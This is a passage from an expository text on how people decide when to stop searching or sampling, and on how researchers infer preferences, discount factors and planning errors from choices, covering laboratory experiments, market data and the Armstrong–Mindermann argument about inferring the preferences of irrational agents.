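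But students searched for much longer than the model predicted. At the rate of pay they had reason to expect, the model predicts about 16 boxes per game, but they opened 26. They would have earned more by opening fewer boxes and playing more games. Gabaix and colleagues are unsure how widely their finding applies, and note that people in earlier search experiments often stopped too soon. The number of boxes students opened also varied only about half as much from game to game as the model predicted. Students seem to have had a general idea of how long a game should take, but adjusted it too little for each game.

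Promising people free information later tests more directly whether they treat each look-up as their last. In the two-signal problem, a single signal is worth nothing, but buying one is worth 0.011 if a second will follow for free. An agent who ignores later learning would value the first signal at nothing in both cases. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports such an experiment. When promised free information later, people who started with a reason to favour one option bought more information, while people with no initial favourite bought less. Both changes fit a forward-looking model, so people can take later learning into account, at least when they are told about it.

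### Recording changes of mind

When people search only some of the available options, they may choose one only because they never saw the alternative. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) show that, without further assumptions, any pattern of final choices could come from an incomplete search. They propose also recording provisional choices. If someone selects one option and then switches to another, they must have seen both, so the switch reveals a preference even if their final choice does not.

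Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), did this with 76 students. The options were amounts of money written out in words as additions and subtractions, so every student presumably preferred the largest but had to work to find it. Students could change their selection at any time during the 120 seconds. The computer then picked a random moment from that period and paid them the amount they had selected then, which gave them a reason to switch as soon as they found a larger amount.

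People switched to a worse option in only about 10% of rounds, as expected if they work out one option fully before going on to the next. The switches can also be used to test whether people stop at an aspiration level, as satisficers do. Caplin and colleagues estimated the levels that best separated the options at which people stopped from those at which they went on. These levels fitted about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted badly, since people who found a good option at once stopped quickly and those who switched most often took longest.

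Another 22 students chose from similar sets without a time limit and received the value of their final choice. On average, they missed the best option 38% of the time and lost 17% of what they could have earned. The table gives their results and estimated aspiration levels.

| Options | Missed the best, short sums | Aspiration level, short sums | Missed the best, long sums | Aspiration level, long sums |
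|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | $10.05 | 24% | $8.41 |
| 20 | 22% | $11.73 | 56% | $8.39 |
| 40 | 29% | $16.38 | 65% | $10.39 |

Aspiration levels were lower for long sums, as they should be if long sums take more effort. But they were higher in the largest sets, whereas an optimal searcher's level, like the flat hunter's, would not depend on set size. The option values came from a known distribution with a mean of about $4, so we can calculate the cost that would make each level optimal. For short sums, this cost is about 32 cents per option in sets of ten and 6 cents in sets of forty. An observer who assumed optimal search would conclude that people found the same arithmetic about five times as unpleasant in the small sets.

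Caplin and colleagues suggest that people bring a habit from everyday life, where a large selection gives them reason to see what is on offer. Because the payment time was random, later search was less likely to affect the payment, so an optimal searcher would have lowered her standard as the seconds passed. They found no evidence that students did so, which is another sign that people follow a rule of thumb.

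Caplin and colleagues tested whether the students could have looked at every option and chosen badly only because of arithmetic mistakes. They estimated how large the mistakes would have to be and simulated the resulting choices. With forty long sums, the simulated students missed the best option 44% of the time, while the real students in the main experiment missed it 81% of the time. Mistakes of that size would also have produced more switches to worse options than the real students made.

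Incomplete search can also look like a preference for certain options. About half the students in the main experiment searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. People chose well among the items they had seen, but they looked at some parts of the display more often than others, which biased their choices. Their rule for when to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

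### Small samples and rare outcomes

In these experiments, one look-up was enough to learn a fact with certainty. People more often learn about an option from a series of varying results, and the number of results they see affects how risky the option looks. In the design psychologists use most, a participant presses two buttons as often as she likes, for free, and each press shows one random payoff. When she has seen enough, she makes a single choice for real money. A second group reads the payoffs and probabilities instead of sampling them.

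Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that the two groups chose very differently. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) gives the results for four of the problems.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
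| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the less likely outcome has less influence on samplers than on readers. In the first row, the rare outcome is winning nothing, which seems to worry readers but not samplers. An observer who knew only the choices and the true probabilities would infer that the readers were cautious and the samplers bold.

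One reason is that people draw few samples. In the 2004 experiment, the median was about 15 draws across both buttons. Wulff and colleagues analysed 55 data sets in which participants decided when to stop, and found a median of 20 draws, or 14 when one of the options was a sure thing. In 36% of cases, the participant missed at least one of the possible outcomes. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble with an 80% chance of winning 4 has a 21% chance of never drawing a zero, and a 58% chance of drawing zeros less often than their true rate of one in five.

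However, small samples can't be the whole explanation. A person who drew seven times from the gamble with a 10% chance of 32, and then took the option with the higher average, would choose the gamble 52% of the time, but only 20% of participants chose it. Wulff and colleagues also looked at cases where the frequencies a participant saw were close to the true probabilities. The gap between samplers and readers persisted in five of the six problems with enough such cases. Experiments that removed or reduced sampling error, for instance by making everyone draw 100 times, still found an average gap of about 15 percentage points.

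Samplers may also give more weight to the last few results. Of 21 studies, 10 found this effect, nine found none and two found that the first results counted more. The size of the overall gap also depends on the problem. It was about 20 percentage points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but when they chose between two gambles, it nearly vanished on one of the two measures Wulff and colleagues used.

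### When a small sample is enough

Hertwig and Timothy Pleskac argued in 2010 that small samples make the difference between options look larger than it is, which makes choosing easier. Wulff and colleagues found this effect in their data, where the typical difference between the two options' average payoffs was about 40% in the samples people drew and 19% in the descriptions people read. Stopping after a few draws may be sensible, but this effect explains why people feel ready to stop more than it justifies their stopping, because an easier choice isn't necessarily a better one.

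A better defence of stopping early is that more draws would often improve the choice very little. The gamble with a 10% chance of 32 is worth 3.2 on average, only 0.2 more than the sure 3, and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 9.6. Someone who picks the option with the higher average in her sample chooses the gamble 52% of the time after seven draws from it and 55% after a hundred. If all she wants is a high average payoff, the other 93 draws barely help her.

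Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum argued in 2014 that deciding on very few samples can be efficient for someone who has many decisions to make. Suppose each sample takes a second and points to the better of two options 70% of the time, and acting on a decision takes three seconds. A person who takes one sample per decision makes 0.175 correct decisions per second. With three samples, she is right 78% of the time but makes only 0.131 correct decisions per second. If acting takes a minute, she makes the most correct decisions per second with nine samples.

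People who sample efficiently should draw more when more is at stake. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues cite, participants drew 11 times, or 33 times when the payoffs were ten times as large. Yet across all the data sets, paying people according to their choices had no significant effect on how much they sampled. People drew slightly more when they could lose money and slightly less in the second half of an experiment. Wulff and colleagues think that later decline is more likely to reflect efficiency than boredom.

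The 25-minute games of Gabaix and colleagues are a harder test of efficiency as an explanation, because they closely match the argument for quick decisions. Students still spent too long on each game, so efficiency can't explain in general when people stop, even if it fits some experiments.

Card-sampling tasks provide evidence that some people stop gathering information too early. Participants turn over up to 25 cards to judge whether yellow or blue is more common. *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum* reports that more compulsive people gather more information before they decide. *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* reports that young people with the disorder perform better because they gather more. If requiring more evidence improves performance,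 the other participants presumably required too little for this task, although they may also have found turning over cards more tedious.

The defence also fails when a rare outcome is disastrous. Suppose an option usually pays 4 but loses 1,000 one time in a hundred. After seven draws, 93% of people will not have seen the loss, so the option will look better to them than a sure 3.

### Offers that cannot be recalled

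In all these tasks, people can go back to an option they have already examined. But a flat or a cheap ticket may not stay available, so a searcher can also go wrong by rejecting too many options. In the secretary problem, the classic example, applicants arrive in random order and the employer learns only how each one ranks among those so far. She succeeds only if she hires the best of all. Her best strategy is to reject the first 37% and then hire the next applicant who is better than all of them.

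Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport ran a well-known experiment on this problem in 1997. *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (Baumann, Singmann and colleagues, 2020) summarises such studies as finding that people generally follow the right kind of strategy but start accepting too early. This mistake reduces their chance of success only slightly. With many applicants, an employer who rejects the first fraction *x* of them before she starts accepting succeeds with probability −*x* ln *x*. This is 37% at the optimum and still 35% if she rejects only the first quarter.

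Few real searches reward only the single best option. Baumann and colleagues therefore asked 129 people to buy plane tickets in a task where every dollar saved counted. In each of 200 rounds, participants saw up to ten prices, one at a time. They could not return to a price they had refused, and they had to buy the tenth ticket if they reached it. Prices averaged $180 with a standard deviation of $20, and participants learned this distribution before they started.

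The optimal rule is to accept any price below a threshold that rises as the tickets run out. A shopper who refuses the ninth ticket has to buy the tenth, which costs $180 on average, so she should accept the ninth if it costs less than $180. Working backwards gives thresholds of about $172 for the eighth ticket, $162 for the fifth and $156 for the first. The optimal threshold rises slowly at first and steeply at the end, but participants' thresholds rose in nearly a straight line.

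As a result, they accepted tickets too readily at first and too reluctantly from the seventh ticket on. They accepted the ninth ticket 28% of the time, when they should have accepted it 50% of the time. On average they stopped at position 4.7, compared with 5.2 for an optimal shopper, and earned 6% less. People search too long whenever the early offers are poor, but the average position alone doesn't show this. The participants did not improve over the 200 rounds, although they learned after each purchase how much they could have saved.

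Short planning explains only the early part of this pattern. A reward-myopic shopper with a bound of a few tickets underestimates how many chances she has left, so she accepts too readily at the start. But if C_g is 2 or more, she plans the ninth ticket correctly and accepts it half the time. A dislike of waiting doesn't explain the later part either, because it would make her accept even more often near the end. An observer who assumed that people stop optimally would infer that they dislike waiting at the start of a search and enjoy it near the end.

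*Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* instead treats people's thresholds as optimal for their own values. In its model, waiting carries a penalty, and people judge each offer as a gain or loss relative to what they expected. A shopper who expected to pay $165 may refuse a ninth ticket at $175 because buying it would feel like a certain loss, and she would rather gamble on the last one. Together with the penalty for waiting, this could produce both kinds of mistake. However, a model that lets values differ from money in several ways can make many different thresholds look optimal, so testing it requires independent evidence of what people expected to pay.

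Wrong beliefs about future offers are another possible explanation. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* studies them with real prices for mobile phone contracts. Expecting the last ticket to be unusually cheap would make a shopper refuse too many late offers, but it would also make her refuse more early offers, and participants accepted too many of those. Baumann and colleagues also checked that participants had learned the distribution of prices, so a general misjudgement of prices is unlikely to explain their results.

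## Market data and the problem of telling the explanations apart

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers set the payoffs, so they could tell poor planning from unusual tastes. Outside the laboratory, they have to estimate people's tastes, beliefs and planning from the same choices.

### Detergent and the value of trying a new brand

In *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996), Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane fitted two models to households' detergent purchases. In both, shoppers don't know how good each brand is and learn from using it and from advertisements. In the myopic model, a shopper buys whatever has the highest expected utility on this occasion, like a reward-myopic agent with C_g = 1. In the forward-looking model, she also counts the benefit of what she will learn from the purchase.

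The data came from 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 51 weeks in the late 1980s. Devices attached to the households' televisions recorded which advertisements reached them (Ching, Erdem and Keane, *Learning Models*, 2013). Three of the seven brands entered the market during the study, so households differed in how well they knew the brands. Erdem and Keane also fitted a purely statistical model, in which a household is more likely to buy brands it has recently bought or seen advertised. The table compares the three models using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

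| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Statistical, without learning | 7,531 |
| Learning, myopic | 7,384 |
| Learning, forward-looking | 7,378 |

The myopic learning model scores 147 points better than the statistical one, and adding foresight improves the score by only 6 more. On this criterion's usual scale, a difference of 6 makes the forward-looking model about 20 times as probable as the myopic one, if the two were equally plausible to begin with. That holds only if both models' other assumptions are correct, such as the assumption that households learn by Bayes' rule. A slightly different assumption about learning could easily shift the scores by more than 6 points.

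The purchases also provided little information about how patient the households were. In the forward-looking model, a shopper multiplies the value of an outcome by a discount factor, β, for each week of delay. Erdem and Keane estimated β at 1.001, with a standard error of 0.02. Compounded over a year, values within two standard errors of that estimate give next year's utility anywhere from an eighth to eight times the weight of today's. They therefore fixed β at 0.995.

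The choice between the two models affects the tastes a researcher infers. Shoppers in both models can dislike risk, which makes them avoid unfamiliar brands. Foresight encourages them to try unfamiliar brands, because those are the brands they have more to learn about. Ching and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from purchase patterns alone how strong each force is.

Suppose a shopper's usual detergent is worth 5 to her, a new one is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8, and one purchase would tell her which. She never tries it because she dislikes the risk. If she considers only the next purchase, the new brand has an expected value of 5.5, so her dislike of the risk must outweigh an expected gain of 0.5. If she plans over ten purchases, trying the new brand and then buying whichever is better has an expected value of 64, compared with 50 for staying with the old one, so her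 dislike of the risk must outweigh an expected gain of 14. Explaining the same loyalty therefore requires a much stronger dislike of risk in a forward-looking model than in a myopic one.

Even the conclusion that households learn depends on assumptions. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain showed in 1984 that hidden differences in taste can explain every apparent effect of past choices if the researcher puts no limit on how people may differ. A household that keeps buying one brand may have learned that the brand is good, or may have liked it all along.

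### Laptops and eye movements

Yang, Toubia and de Jong (2015), in *A Bounded Rationality Model of Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement*, used eye movements as well as choices to learn about tastes. Their 70 participants each answered 20 questions about which of four laptops they preferred. Each question showed a grid with one column per laptop and one row for each of six attributes. One participant would win €800 to spend on a laptop chosen according to his or her answers. On average, people looked at about 70% of the cells in the grid.

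The model applies directed cognition, from the previous section, to each glance at the grid. It also allows for a person who needs several looks to remember a cell, gets tired, and finds it easier to look at nearby cells. Yang and colleagues compared this model with the standard one, which ignores eye movements and assumes people have read the whole grid. The table shows each model's estimates of how much each attribute mattered to people.

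| Attribute | Standard model | With eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 28.1% | 33.5% |
| Price | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Screen size | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Hard drive | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Antivirus subscription | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Support subscription | 9.1% | 7.6% |

The model with eye movements also predicted choices better. Yang and colleagues kept the last four questions out of the fit, and this model predicted them about as well when fitted to eight questions as the standard model did when fitted to 12.

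Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler model of the same data, which ignored any cell a person had not looked at, but this made predictions worse. If someone comparing laptops skips the antivirus row, that doesn't affect the simpler model's estimate of how much she values antivirus software, whereas the full model treats it as a sign that she cares little about it. That inference is usually sensible, but she might also skip the row because she wrongly believes that the laptops hardly differ in it.

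Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which people expect to learn nothing from the next glance, which corresponds to an update-myopic agent with C_m = 0. It fitted worse than the main model, in which C_m is 1. They did not fit a model with a larger C_m because it would have taken too much computation. Their results suggest that people anticipate learning from the next glance, but don't show whether they also anticipate learning from later glances.

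The main model assigns a positive utility to glancing at a neighbouring cell, as if people enjoyed reading the grid, and some may have. But a person who foresaw the combined benefit of several glances would also look for longer than someone who planned only one. In this model, the extra looking can be explained only as enjoyment.

### Why choices fit any discount factor

John Rust proved in 1994 that, in the standard models, choices alone are compatible with any discount factor. Economists are still looking for ways to estimate discount factors from choices, and they need some further assumption to do so. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) proposes assuming that payoffs have a shape that economic theory suggests.

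Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, show what a researcher must assume to infer people's utilities from their choices. Even with unlimited data, and assuming that people have correct beliefs about what will follow from their choices, the researcher has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random part of utility, and the utility of one reference option, both now and later. Whatever values she picks for these, exactly one set of remaining utilities fits the data, and it fits perfectly. So for any model in which people plan ahead, a model in which they ignore the future and have different utilities fits the data equally well.

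For example, a man decides each Saturday whether to go for a practice run and each Sunday whether to enter a race. He practises on 69% of Saturdays. He enters the race 90% of the time when he has practised and 50% when he hasn't. The researcher sets α to 1 and the utility of staying at home to 0 on both days.

Economists usually interpret the randomness in softmax choice as passing tastes that the researcher can't observe, so they count it as part of utility. Under that interpretation, the expected utility of being free to choose on Sunday is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of staying at home. This is 2.3 if he has practised and 0.7 if he hasn't, so practising raises the value of Sunday by 1.6. The probability of 69% on Saturday corresponds to an advantage of 0.8 for practising over staying at home. If *u* is how much he enjoys the practice run itself, then

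$$u + 1.6\,\beta = 0.8$$

One equation can't determine both *u* and β, so we can't tell whether he enjoys practising and gives no thought to Sunday, or dislikes practising and does it for the sake of the race. Watching him for more weekends would make the percentages more precise but would not add a second equation.

### What would reveal the discount factor

A second equation could come from something that changes the value of Sunday but not how pleasant it is to run on Saturday. Suppose some races offer a prize, which he learns about on Friday. With a prize, he enters 98% of the time if he has practised and 60% if he hasn't, so in that case practising raises the value of Sunday by 3.0. The table shows how often he would practise under three discount factors.

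| β | Enjoyment of practising | Practises, no prize | Practises, prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 82% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 69% | 90% |

Economists call the assumption that the prize does not affect his enjoyment of Saturday an exclusion restriction. It would fail if excitement about the prize made practising more fun. In the detergent study, the frequency of a brand's advertising and the variability of its price play the same role as the prize. They affect what a shopper expects of her future opportunities but not the utility of today's purchase. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) lists other examples, such as the resale price students expect for a textbook and the quality console buyers expect of future games.

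Abbring and Daljord also prove that an exclusion restriction is less powerful than many researchers had assumed. It narrows the discount factor, β, to a finite set that may contain more than one value. In a simplified example, suppose news about an option raises its payoff one period ahead by 10 and lowers its payoff two periods ahead by 10. The news changes the option's present value by 10β − 10β². If this change is 2.1, β could be either 0.3 or 0.7. Abbring and Daljord show that β has a unique value in some kinds of problem, including those in which the agent decides when to stop.

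In practice, researchers often combine an exclusion restriction with assumptions about the form of the payoffs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) points out that it is then unclear how much each contributes to the estimate. Even a simple assumption about payoffs can narrow the range of possible estimates. If the researcher knew only that the man dislikes practising, she could conclude that β is above 0.5.

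These results concern people who discount exponentially and have correct beliefs. Allowing for hyperbolic discounting, mistaken beliefs or a planning bound adds unknowns that the researcher must estimate from the same choices. In the running example, a man with C_g = 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 0, however much the prize changes. A researcher who varied the prize could learn that he ignores Sunday, but not whether he fails to think of it or doesn't care about it.

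### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Ching and colleagues accept that choices alone can't settle such questions, and use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the principle is not enough if people's planning may be flawed in any way at all.

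They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help. She has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner.

Take the woman from the chocolate problem who values chocolate at 12, plans one pull ahead and never tries the unknown arm. All of these explanations produce her policy:

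- She values chocolate at 12 and plans one pull ahead.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces these actions whatever she values.
- She plans perfectly, and all she values is taking exactly the actions that she takes.
- She values every action except the ones she takes, and always does what she values least.
- She dislikes chocolate as much as the first woman likes it, and plans one pull ahead to get the worst result.

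The same trick works for any policy and any reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy is compatible with every preference a person could have.

This matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, and her behaviour gives no clue which is which. A helper who presses the wrong button leaves her 2 worse off than the right one would. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 1, which is the best the helper can guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes the loss at least half of the worst possible.

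### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Most of the five explanations look contrived, and one might expect a preference for simplicity to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A program that contains a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction to run one on the other and produce the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest explanation of it.
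2. The second, third and fourth explanations above need only a few lines of code beyond the policy itself. They are therefore close to the simplest explanations available.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few lines. Every sensible explanation therefore has an opposite of about the same complexity.
4. The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the contrived ones.

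The first two steps hold in any ordinary programming language, although Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a strange language in which the steps fail. A more serious problem is the meaning of "close". Under the usual measure of simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits makes the shorter explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the longer one. A few lines of code can take up more than ten bits. The contrived explanations could therefore be much less probable than the simplest one even though, by this argument, they are not much longer.

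This objection is weaker against the third step. A program that searches for the highest value is no shorter than one that searches for the lowest, and a list of gains is no shorter than a list of losses. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to think that people pursue what they like rather than what they hate.

The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person on different occasions. They also note that nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, despite many attempts.

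These points show that human judgements about rationality are complicated, but not that the sensible explanation is longer than the policy. The shortest way to describe a chess program's moves in every position may well be to state how it scores positions and how far it searches. If human behaviour is similar, the shortest description of a person's policy already contains something like her values and her way of planning. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the contrived ones, and the observer would still need a reason other than simplicity to choose it.

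Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the contrived explanations remain even if the measure includes running time. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the explanation that the woman values nothing, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the explanation that she values exactly what she does. Requiring the reward function and planner to be equally complex rules out both of these explanations, but not the sign-reversed one.

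In practice, researchers consider only some of the possible planners. The models in the earlier sections attach a fixed utility to each outcome and include only planners that try to get more utility, with a few specific flaws. This excludes the contrived explanations before the researcher has seen any choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions and argue that people must share them, since people often agree about what others want. Their theorem therefore implies that an estimate of 12 for chocolate depends partly on assumptions that no choice could confirm, not that the estimate is wrong.

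Knowing how a person reaches a decision could help tell the explanations apart. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse than hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. These explanations involve opposite preferences but the same action. Observing her thoughts would distinguish them if the observer could tell whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob.

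### Learning a person's errors from known rewards

One reply is to measure how a person plans in tasks where her preferences are known, then apply the result where they aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in 2019. Shah's team trained a flexible model of the planner, either on tasks with known rewards or by first assuming that the person is nearly rational and then adjusting the model to fit her errors.

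In the chocolate problem, for example, suppose the researcher replaces chocolate with $12 and champagne with $20, and the woman values money in proportion to its amount. With ten pulls left, she still refuses to try the unknown arm, so her planning bound must be 3 or less. When she later refuses to explore with real chocolate, the researcher concludes only that it is worth more than 6 to her. A researcher who assumed optimal planning would have concluded that it was worth more than 16.2.

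This method works only if she plans equally far ahead in both tasks. She may not, since people in the planning experiments adapted their planning to the environment and searched more deeply as they gained skill. The method also assumes that she wants more money, which few people would dispute.

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) applies a similar idea to recommendations on Twitter. Clicks, likes and replies are doubtful evidence of what a user values, since people often click on things that annoy them. Milli therefore assumes that one rare signal, such as a request not to see an item again, is reliable, and uses it to learn how to interpret the rest. The assumption still can't be checked from the clicks alone, but it concerns one signal instead of everything a user does.

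### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

Every model of a person is wrong to some extent, so researchers also study how much a model's errors affect the preferences inferred from it. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied which wrong models still lead to the right preferences. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that a small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred rewards, but that under certain conditions the error in the rewards stays in proportion to the error in the model.

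For example, a woman chooses between two dishes by softmax with α = 1, except that 1% of the time she presses the wrong button on the menu screen. The observer doesn't know about these slips. If one dish is worth 1 more to her than the other, she orders it 72.6% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the observer estimates the difference at 0.98. If the dish is worth 50 more, she orders it 99% of the time, and the observer estimates the difference at only 4.6. The slips barely affect the estimate when she often chooses either dish, but they distort it greatly when she would otherwise almost never choose the worse one.

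The refusals in the chocolate problem are the harmful kind, because an optimal planner who values chocolate at 12 would almost never refuse to explore with a hundred pulls left. To limit the damage, an observer should therefore rely more on choices that have similar explanations under several models of the person, such as single pulls, than on choices that are nearly impossible under one model.

A simpler model of a person is sometimes safer. Milli compares two assumptions about people who demonstrate what they want. One is that they simply choose good options, and the other is that they are teaching and choose whatever makes their preferences clearest. Milli proves that the first assumption is more robust, even though people sometimes do teach.

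### When mistakes reveal more

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan pointed out in 2021 that a flaw in planning can even help an observer who knows about it. Noise is the simplest example. A diner who never makes mistakes always picks noodles over pizza, whether she likes them slightly more or much more. A softmax diner with α = 1 picks noodles 52% of the time if the difference in utility is 0.1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so an observer can estimate the strength of her preference from how often she makes mistakes.

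Short planning can have the same effect. Suppose the observer wants to know whether chocolate is worth 8 or 12 to someone with ten pulls left. An optimal agent tries the unknown arm in both cases, then takes champagne if she finds it and chocolate if she doesn't, so the observer can't tell the two values apart from her choices. An agent with C_g = 2 tries the unknown arm only if chocolate is worth less than 9.2, so the observer can tell from her first choice. But an observer who wrongly assumed that she planned optimally would be misled by her refusal to explore.

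### Data that separate the explanations

Ordinary choices rarely show which explanation is right, but a researcher can collect data on which the explanations' predictions differ. The table gives the predictions for someone who plans optimally except for one flaw. "Early stopping" here means update-myopia with C_m = 1, and "odd beliefs" means undue pessimism about unfamiliar options. The first row shows how willing she is to explore at the start of a run.

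| Data | Short planning | Early stopping | Discounting | Noise | Odd beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of different length | Explores more only until the run reaches her bound | Explores more in longer runs if one try could change her choice, otherwise never explores | Explores more in longer runs, but by less and less | Explores more in longer runs, with random exceptions | Explores more, but only in quite long runs |
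| Free information about the true odds | No change | No change | No change | No change | Explores as an optimal agent would |
| Free information about what an option pays | Uses it if the payoff is within her bound | Chooses well | Chooses well unless the better payoff comes late | Still makes errors, mostly small ones | Chooses well |
| Offer of commitment | Won't pay | Won't pay | Pays if hyperbolic and sophisticated | May pay to remove any bad option | Won't pay |
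| Records of search | Ignores payoffs beyond her bound | Stops while a series of look-ups is still worth its cost | Looks up late payoffs if they are large, but gives them less weight | Finds the best option but sometimes picks another | Skips options that she expects to be bad |
| Response times | Stop rising when the problem extends beyond her bound | Short, even when several more look-ups would help | Longest when an early and a late reward seem equally good | Longest when options are close in value | Short, even when she is wrong |

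No single row separates all five explanations, so a researcher has to combine several rows. Suppose someone refuses to explore even in very long runs. Telling her the true odds tests whether she is too pessimistic. If she still refuses, the researcher can reveal what the unfamiliar option pays, in a case where the payoff is good but arrives after several steps. She will now take the option if she had stopped gathering information too early, but not if she plans only a few steps ahead. A steep discounter may also refuse, but she would accept a large enough payoff, while a short-sighted planner ignores any payoff beyond her planning bound.

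Researchers can also use offers of commitment to tell whether seemingly random choices are mistakes or reflect passing tastes. Suppose a softmax diner with α = 1 faces a menu with one dish worth 3 and another worth 2. Both interpretations predict the same orders, but they differ on what she would pay to change the menu. If her random choices are mistakes, and she knows that she makes them, she expects a utility of 2.73 and would pay up to 0.27 to have the worse dish removed. If they reflect passing tastes, as economists usually assume, the worse dish raises her expected utility from 3 to 3.31, and she would pay up to 0.31 to keep it.

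Choices between menus can also help reveal the preferences of people who face temptation. Milli studies people who can restrict their options in advance and then choose from what is left. An observer who ignores temptation can't tell from the final choice what someone wanted beforehand, because a person who always gives in and orders cake looks like a person who wanted cake all along. But if she foresees the temptation, she will prefer a menu without cake. Milli proves that comparisons between menus are enough to recover such preferences, and that for *n* items the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to *n*² log *n*, or *n* log *n* if an approximate answer is enough.

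The row on response times is the most speculative. The basic models don't specify how long a choice takes, so the row's predictions depend on the further assumption that people spend time on every step they consider. A person may also answer quickly because she has faced the same problem many times, or slowly just because she was distracted.
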